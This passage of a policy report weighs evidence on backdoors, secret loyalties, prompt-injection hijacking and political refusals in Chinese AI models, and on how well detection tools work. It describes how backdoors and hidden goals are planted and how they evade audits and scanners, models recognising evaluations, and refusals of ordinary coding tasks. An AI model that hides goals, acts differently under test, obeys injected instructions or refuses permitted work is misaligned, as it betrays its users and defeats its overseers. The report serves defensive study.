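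In their own experiments, Sumit and colleagues put a trigger for a fixed refusal in 150 of the 3,000 requests used for distillation. When the trigger was at a random place in the request, Qwen teachers refused 96 percent of the time, but their students refused only 16 percent of the time. Gemma students in the same setup refused 79 percent of the time, but they also became more likely than their teachers to refuse when given meaningless strings that were not the trigger. When the trigger always came at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples without a teacher. A backdoor in a distilled model may therefore come from whoever supplied the requests and answers rather than from the model it imitates.

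Distillation can pass on traits that the answers do not mention. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A second model trained on the remaining lists then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared only when the two models shared the same base model.

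Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and found the effect fragile. It occurred when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save computing power, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually required the model to have the same standing instructions during use as during training. In one Qwen model, the preference for wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent with matching instructions, but only to about 13 percent without them. This explanation may not cover every case, since Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains them for customers. A preference for wolves is also very different from an instruction to sabotage a substation.

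There is a good case for extending a ban to derivatives that contain the banned developer's weights, because a backdoor can survive a good deal of later training. No experiment supports exempting a derivative after a fixed amount of extra training. In the 7-billion-weight model, the same training left one backdoor working 20 percent of the time and a second working 76 percent of the time.

The case is weaker for a model that an American firm made by training its own weights on DeepSeek's answers, because the firm chose the requests and can inspect the answers. By contrast, DeepSeek trained its Llama versions itself, so it could have planted whatever it liked in them. Software that only borrows DeepSeek's published training methods inherits nothing from its weights. The technical risk therefore differs greatly between the kinds of product the DHS order might cover.

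### Sabotage, bias and accident

A model can also harm its user without anyone planning it. Political bias usually comes from the training data or from rules about what the model may discuss, and a developer may intend it. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of subversion because it tends to show whenever the subject comes up, so evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. They add that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so such tests can easily become political.

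A model can also have security flaws that come from carelessness rather than intent. It may write insecure code because it learned from insecure code, or follow malicious instructions because its developer spent little on safeguards. An attacker can still exploit these flaws.

Training can also have side effects that surprise the developer. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models only on examples of insecure code. The models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made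 it.

A backdoor differs from all of these because someone chose the condition that activates it, but it is hard to tell from a single failure whether anyone did. If a coding assistant writes a flawed login check, the flaw could be sabotage or the kind of mistake every coding model makes. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack that exploits this ambiguity, in which a coding model adds flaws only to American software and keeps their number within the normal range for AI-written code.

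Flaws that clustered around one kind of customer would be better evidence of sabotage, but not proof. The Grok case shows that a model can favour a particular person without anyone having arranged it. Censorship of political topics shows that the developer shapes answers to suit its government, which bears on the developer's independence. It is not good evidence that the same model will sabotage a power grid, because the developer has little reason to hide the censorship and may be legally required to impose it.

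### Hidden loyalties

The backdoors in most of these experiments produce one fixed response. An intelligence service might get more from a model that could work out how to help in different situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

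Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first experimental models of a limited secret loyalty. They trained Qwen models of three sizes, up to 32 billion weights, to encourage users with certain extreme views towards harmful acts that would benefit one politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations where it was meant to, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations where it was not. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favoured never detected the loyalty using fixed sets of questions.

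The loyalty was much harder to install than a simple backdoor. In the same kind of training, a fixed trigger and response worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. It was also less reliable in unfamiliar settings. When an automated auditor that knew everything about the loyalty ran the conversations, the rate fell to between 40 and 50 percent, and some untrained models gave similar-looking answers. Versions trained on more diluted data showed the loyalty in at most 3 of 100 automated audits. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could close the gap.

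A broader loyalty would have to recognise opportunities its makers had not foreseen and choose its own actions. Whether anyone can build one with current methods is an open question, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* stresses that subtly favouring someone is far from reasoning strategically on their behalf. The loyalty might also generalise wrongly, so that a model meant to help one government began praising authoritarian governments in general and revealed its loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises this possibility but notes that experiments so far show little sign of it. A larger problem for the attacker, it says, is that later training may remove the loyalty unless the model also learns to resist correction.

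Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they considered were not aware, intelligent or independent enough to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but expected that models might soon be. Models have improved a good deal during 2026, so that judgement may already be out of date.

Complex hidden aims are unreliable, which matters more for some attacks than for others. An intelligence service that wanted a model to misdirect a grid operator during a crisis might get only one chance, and it could not rehearse on the operator's own system. A service that wanted to add occasional flaws to very large amounts of code could accept a model that usually failed to add them.

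## What have tests of Chinese models found?

People who test a released Chinese model don't know what, if anything, is hidden in it or what would trigger it, unlike the researchers who planted the backdoors in the experiments above. They can only give the model tasks, compare its results with those of other models, and try to explain the differences.

Public tests have found that some Chinese models follow instructions planted by attackers, help with requests that American models refuse, and promote Beijing's political views. Two models also appeared to write less secure code for certain customers. No public test has found a deliberate backdoor in any Chinese model.

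Most of the official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, NIST. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from local copies of the weights, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), so its findings concern the weights and not the flaws in DeepSeek's app that DHS later cited.

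Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be sound, but the headline ratios need some explanation.

### Hijacked agents

An agent is a model that operates other software to carry out a task. Suppose the grid operator lets its log model send email. An attacker could hide text in a supplier's fault report instructing the model to forward the network's passwords. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker has hijacked the agent.

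In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. NIST's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates, which an operator would want to know because the same ratio could mean 60 percent against 5 percent or 6 percent against 0.5 percent.

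More recent results are better for at least one Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested agents in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers drew on 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models seems about right.

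CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra protections switched on, which can include separate filters that screen requests and answers, but it added no such protections to the Chinese models. The comparison fairly reflects what a user gets by subscribing to an American service or by downloading a Chinese model and adding nothing. It can't show that the Chinese weights are worse than the American ones, because part of the American score comes from software outside the weights. An operator could put its own filters around GLM-5.2.

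A small test from May 2026 compares the models more evenly. Wizwand's public leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, lists how often attacks hidden in documents succeeded against five models that apparently had no added protections.

| Model | Developer's country | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | China | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | United States | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 30% |
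| Kimi K2.5 | China | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0% |

Fifty cases are too few to rank the models precisely, but the differences within each country are large. Kimi K2.5 did better than two of the three American models. This suggests that resistance to hijacking depends mostly on how much work a developer has put into it. A foreign intelligence service could exploit a model that is easy to hijack, but any criminal could too, which makes the weakness poor evidence that anyone planted it.

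### Requests that a model should refuse

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests made with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The most likely explanation is weak safety training rather than deliberate design, because a developer gains no obvious advantage over its own users by letting them misuse its model.

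GLM-5.2 did much better on plainly malicious requests. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated harmful or unauthorised purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests even under the most effective jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI stated no harmful purpose and asked it to build working attack code for known software flaws, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

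The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted attacks and that its safeguards did not prevent this.

Weak refusals should carry fairly little weight when a defence ministry decides whether to adopt a model, because they mainly endanger people outside the ministry. The ministry's staff are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, and they may have good reasons to ask about attacks, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Refusals also give little lasting protection in any open-weight model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

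Avoiding Chinese models does not protect an organisation from attackers who use them. The committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026.

### How capable the newer models are

CAISI's published work on newer Chinese models has focused largely on their capabilities. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In spring 2026, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, though still about eight months behind the leading American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country when it was released in June 2026, and its overall abilities were similar to those of a leading American model from six months earlier.

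Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because the problems may have appeared in its training data. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so exposure to the public problems may not fully explain GLM-5.2's lower score on PortBench. Buyers still have reason to be wary of a developer's own figures. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

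Hacking ability has grown especially fast. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and about step 28 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack.

Z.AI then released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST identified Z.AI's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

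These results matter to a user mainly because hacking ability makes a model's other faults more dangerous. If an attacker hijacks an agent that can break into computers, the agent could do far more damage inside the operator's network than an older model could. But a test of hacking ability measures how useful a model is to someone who directs it to attack, not whether the model would attack its own user unprompted.

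### Political answers and refusals

CAISI found in 2025 that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the defence news site iHLS. A US government body is not a neutral judge of which answers are misleading. Still, Taiwan's tests of Chinese apps found much the same thing, and Chinese rules require developers to keep their models in line with official values. The developers' intent is reasonably clear here, but it is an intent to censor. CAISI did not repeat the test when it assessed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

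Censorship can also affect technical work. In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large American technology and consulting firm, compared four Chinese models that programmers commonly use (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. All four Chinese models refused some programming tasks for US agencies on subjects sensitive in China, according to the firm's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). MiniMax consistently refused to check the code of an American weapons system for security flaws.

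Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the cause unusually easy to see. When the testers asked DeepSeek V4-Pro for a web application on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, its written reasoning mentioned the ban and concluded that it had "better" decline. Kimi's stated reasons were similar.

To separate this from a general reluctance to help the US government, Booz Allen sensibly wrote matching tasks about Russia, such as detecting Russian hackers instead of Chinese ones. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* claims in its technical appendix that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese version "in all cases". But the firm's own chart shows average refusal rates of 2 to 80 percent for the five models, so no model refused every time. Two of the listed tasks, an app for Chinese whistleblowers and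 a messaging system for Uyghurs abroad, also have no Russian counterpart. The models probably do treat China differently, but less consistently than the firm claims.

An open refusal is a nuisance for a high-assurance user, and could be a serious one during an urgent job, but the user can see it and switch to another model. A model that accepts a job and then does it badly is a harder problem, because the user may not notice.

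### Less secure code for some customers

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published evidence that DeepSeek-R1 might do this. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's own service, and gave the model 50 programming tasks. The company varied a short description of the customer, which should not have affected how to write secure code. With no description, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while the Western models in the comparison almost always accepted them.

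CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code for these customers. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that this association had affected the code it wrote. Training on insecure code has led other models to endorse violence, so this explanation is plausible.

The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent could also be due to chance. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, which gives about 250 programs for each description. With that many programs, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in thirty for any one description. CrowdStrike tried more than a hundred descriptions, so luck alone could produce a couple of increases of that size. This calculation is rough, because repeated answers to the same task are not independent. CrowdStrike reported increases for several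 subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, and that pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

For most users, the 19 percent rate matters more than the increase. If nearly one in five programs has a serious flaw when the model has no information about the customer, every program needs a security review anyway.

The finding should also interest governments that distrust American models. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, argued that Chinese officials surely know about the CrowdStrike result. Lohn thinks they understand that developers' worldviews can shape their models, and that developers might even be able to trigger them, because these officials place such demands on their own companies.

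### Code written for the US government

Booz Allen's programming tests are closer to a defence user's concerns. The firm reported more than 2,800 trials. The chart that drew most attention compares security flaws in code written for no specified user with those in code written "for a United States federal agency". Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent when the code was for the agency. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's scores rose much less, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

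The study also included a developer at a US defence contractor, but the 130 percent figure does not come from that persona. It would have been a poor comparison because the contractor's prompt tells the model that its code will undergo rigorous security review and that it takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The neutral prompt only tells the model to build the project. Any difference in results could therefore come from the customer's identity or from the request for secure code.

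Booz Allen reports no statistical test of whether the changes in its chart exceeded chance. The appendix counts 3,389 runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities and attributes the gap to refusals. If those 1,016 were spread evenly across the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have fewer than eight programs. The firm repeated some tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may rest on more programs than that, but the firm should have published the number.

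Claude's result gives a rough sense of how much these scores might change without deliberate manipulation. Its score improved by 18 percent, although nobody suspects Anthropic of deliberately making it write better code for federal agencies. Either the mention of a federal agency had some innocent effect or the scores are noisy, and either explanation could account for the changes for MiniMax and DeepSeek. Qwen3-Coder's increase of 130 percent is too large to dismiss, although a percentage can exaggerate a small change if the starting score was low.

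If Qwen's result is real, deliberate targeting is only one explanation. Perhaps Qwen has learned that government software tends to be old and badly written, and imitates it. Booz Allen could have tested this explanation, because its 27 descriptions included a Chinese central government agency, an American bank, an American power grid operator and a local football fan club. If Qwen's code got just as bad for the Chinese agency, the problem would lie in how it writes government software. Code that got worse only for American customers would be much more alarming, but the published chart doesn't show either comparison.

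The same study provides some evidence against a common Chinese policy of sabotage. Moonshot is subject to the same laws as Alibaba, but its model Kimi wrote equally secure code for the federal agency and performed best overall. One American model is too few to show how American models in general would behave.

Booz Allen sells technology and advice to the US government, including its defence agencies. It used the study to recommend banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and to advertise its own investment in tools for analysing them. It describes the flaws as "highly obfuscated", which sounds like deliberate concealment, but its evidence is that standard scanners missed them. The firm acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

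### Whether anyone has found a backdoor

According to the appendix, the models also "did not generate backdoors", meaning secret ways into the programs they wrote, not backdoors in the models themselves. Qwen's result is roughly what a backdoor aimed at one customer would produce, but the innocent explanations would also account for it.

The duties of CAISSI, the American government center that succeeded CAISI, include assessing adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe no test for these, and NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation does not mention one. The American government may know more than it has published, since the House committees' report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

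The lack of a public case is still some evidence against backdoors in Chinese models. American agencies and security companies have strong reasons to expose one, and they have widely publicised much lesser faults. It is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary defects, because the testers did not know what trigger to try.

Qwen3-Coder is the obvious model to test next. Its weights are public, so any government laboratory could repeat Booz Allen's comparison with several hundred programs for each customer, including Chinese and European agencies. This would take little effort compared with the harm of either banning the model without good reason or trusting it with defence software. A repeatable increase for American agencies alone would be good grounds for keeping Qwen away from their code, even if nobody could establish whether Alibaba intended it.

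## How much doubt can testing remove?

Repeating Booz Allen's comparison with several hundred programs per customer would show fairly precisely how often Qwen3-Coder writes flawed code for the customers in the test. It would show much less about requests the testers never tried. A short calculation quantifies what clean results establish and helps explain why they offer so little protection against someone who has hidden something on purpose.

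### What a clean record establishes

Suppose the grid operator gives its log model 3,000 fault reports, and the engineers who check the summaries find no serious omission. That result may be luck, and the model may still occasionally leave out something serious. If it does so in a fraction p of its summaries, the chance of n good summaries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 3,000 good summaries, the operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 1 in 630.

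The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble the model's real work. Three thousand rewordings of one report amount to little more than one test. Tests on reports from a mild summer may also be a poor guide to how the model will perform in an ice storm, when dozens of faults occur at once and the summaries matter most.

Showing that a system meets a strict safety target takes a great many tests. The protective device described earlier was allowed to fail at most once in 5,000 faults, so a model doing that job would have to handle about 15,000 test faults without a failure. Some safety-critical systems have had to meet a far stricter target, a chance of failure below one in a billion per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers can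 save time by running many copies of a program at once, but each copy needs its own realistic work.

In an earlier paper prompted by that target, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could establish what testing alone could not. They considered how quickly faults had become rarer as programmers fixed them, calculations from the reliability of a system's parts, and the quality of the engineering. Combining these with test results helped, but not nearly enough to establish such low failure rates for complex software. They advised engineers to accept that no solution existed and to design systems accordingly. Their argument concerned mistakes by programmers who wanted the software to work.

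### A trigger that someone chose

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a deliberate fault. Researchers train a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. They also poison part of the training data so that the model agrees with the user's suggestion whenever the request begins with "Quartz ledger:". On questions without that phrase, the model is right about 88 percent of the time, as it would be without the backdoor.

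Testers would have to guess the phrase to find this backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Suppose the odds are slightly better, and one in every billion prompts contains the trigger. A million random tests would then have a 0.1 percent chance of including it, and testers would need about 3 billion tests for a 95 percent chance. They would also have to notice the backdoor's effect, and in a model that gets 12 percent of ordinary questions wrong, one more wrong answer would attract no attention.

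The rule of three still holds here, but only for ordinary prompts. After a million clean tests, the operator can be confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in every million of them. That rate does not limit an attacker who knows the phrase and can put it in a document on the day of a crisis. Every copy of the model that processes the document may then fail, so running three copies and comparing their answers, a common protection against random faults, would not help.

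Testers can do better than random guessing when the attacker cannot send text to the model. Such an attacker has to choose a trigger that arises in the target's own work, such as an agency's name or a type of transformer. Tests that use the operator's real documents have a reasonable chance of including such a trigger. The CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies, which varied the customer, could also have caught one. Neither approach is likely to find an arbitrary trigger phrase.

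A capable model may also distinguish a test from real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed by Anthropic researchers, that translates a model's internal activity into text. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model had internally identified a situation as an evaluation without writing this down. An attacker could make such recognition part of a backdoor's trigger, so that the backdoor stayed inactive in anything that looked like a test and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

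### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

A user who has the weights can look for a backdoor directly instead of guessing, but even this provably fails for some simple models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers one that performs well in every check, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can tell any applicant how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

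In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no examiner with a feasible amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at whether a given classifier is backdoored or honestly trained. An examiner with unlimited time might still succeed. The guarantee also depends on what the examiner can see. A "black-box" examiner can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while a "white-box" examiner has the complete description of the classifier, including its weights.

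Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a black-box undetectable backdoor into any classifier with digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce one. A dishonest firm adds a component to the classifier that looks for a valid signature in small details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. Testers without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Even if they obtain some triggered inputs, they cannot make new ones. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

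The white-box guarantee is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which passes data through a layer of randomly chosen functions, and to simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest firm uses the correct data and training procedure but replaces the random numbers with numbers that have a secret pattern.

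Each version depends on a certain mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice. For random Fourier features, spotting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in grids with very many dimensions. Cryptographers base some encryption on the same family of problems. For the simple networks, the problem is to efficiently find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. A fast method for either problem would remove the guarantee for that version.

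The white-box theorem does not cover language models, which have many layers and learn most of their weights from text. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues applied part of the idea to a language model by writing a cryptographic check into its weights, so that a defender who had the weights still could not work out the trigger. They acknowledged that a defender might notice that something was there.

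Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by giving the model poisoned examples, which is the more common method, cannot teach it a rule for recognising the trigger that is too complex for a defender to learn. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover it.

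Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no version that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard.

A defence ministry choosing a model has no examples of the trigger, and they are hard to obtain. Kaneko's result is more useful after an attack, when investigators can collect inputs that set off the backdoor and work out what else would. It also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the randomness of training, as a state-directed developer could. Together, the two results suggest that no scanner can guarantee that a model from a distrusted developer is clean. They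 do not show that real backdoors are usually this well hidden, so how scanners have performed in practice also matters.

### What the US detection programme achieved

The largest public attempt to build such scanners was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what it achieved. In each round, the organisers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams then submitted programs that scored unseen models for signs of a backdoor. The organisers knew the right answers because they had made all the backdoors.

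The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when there are similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour, adjusting a candidate trigger until it reliably produces the same suspicious output on many different inputs. If a very small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

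The report gives its results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Individual teams' scores for trigger inversion ranged from 0.61 to 1.00, and the best was above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds listed. Two teams scored 1.00 in the round on language models.

One of those teams, led by Purdue University, looked for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Its program, BAIT, tries every word fragment as the start of an answer and checks how confidently the model continues across many ordinary requests. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it with unusual confidence once given the first fragment. On a wider collection of 125 language models, most of which the team had trained, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for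 older methods.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence of how detectors would perform on the models a ministry might want to use. That round used versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The backdoors produced fixed text, and the organisers included only those that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When they tried the top four detectors on 12 similar models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered most detectors' scores only slightly. The problem still matters for derivatives, because the backdoors that survived further training in Zhan and colleagues' experiments would all fall in the weaker group.

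False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often develop what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors have trouble telling these from planted backdoors, and an attacker can exploit some of them. A buyer must also decide how suspicious a model has to be before rejecting it. A stricter cut-off catches more backdoors but also excludes more harmless models, and two detectors with the same AUC score can perform very differently at the cut-off the buyer chooses.

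Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of the organisers' models. Many became much less accurate when the organisers changed ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights. A user downloading a foreign model may not know its settings and usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

Some of the programme's own researchers also showed how to avoid detection. Trigger inversion works partly because a planted backdoor usually tolerates small changes to its trigger, so the search can approach it gradually. A technique called GRASP defeated trigger inversion by training the model to respond only to a much more exact trigger, and the backdoor kept working. Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge" and list models with more than 7 billion weights among the gaps in their work.

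### Microsoft's scanner

In 2026 Microsoft researchers published Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect, and without retraining the model. Models sometimes memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner gets the model to produce text without a specific request, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers and internal activity as a trigger would.

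According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 (88 percent) models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models trained to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. These were known backdoors in experimental models, so the figures do not show how often the scanner would find one that a foreign developer had tried to conceal.

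Both figures are also uncertain because the samples were small. With only 41 backdoored models, the true detection rate for backdoors of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 95 percent. The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. A ministry that scanned 100 harmless models might therefore reject none of them or as many as 20.

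The method works only if the model reproduces something related to the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor that caused an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated unprompted was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the internal activity of two models, made that text stand out. Combining the two methods may therefore work better than sampling alone, although even a larger sample might contain nothing relevant.

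They also applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had released for general use. Of the groups of requests they tried, those on politically sensitive Chinese topics produced by far the most unusual results, which the researchers attribute to deliberate censorship training. This is encouraging because the researchers had not planted the behaviour. But it was relatively easy to find, since people already suspected censorship and the researchers could include the right topics.

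### Searching for a hidden goal

Other researchers have tested whether skilled people can find a hidden goal rather than a fixed trigger. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the goal. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

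Most users of a foreign open-weight model have the weights but not the training data, so they fall between the two. The model in this exercise was also easier to detect than a backdoored one would be, because its goal affected many ordinary conversations, unlike the narrow loyalty that uninformed auditors missed in Lamerton and Roger's experiments.

Newer tools have reduced the need for training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their text-translation tool to AI agents and had them investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it and could succeed even without the training data. The team has also released versions of the tool for some popular open models, so a government laboratory could try the approach on foreign weights. Again, the people running the test had created the fault and knew it was there.

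A simpler tool is a linear probe, a formula that turns a model's internal activity into a warning score as the model works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes recognised that a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave with AUC scores above 0.99, in some cases without any information about the trigger. In TrojAI, probes averaged 0.998 on backdoors whose planted text came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Small choices by the attacker can therefore make a large difference to detection. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it may be more useful as an alarm during operation than as a test before purchase.

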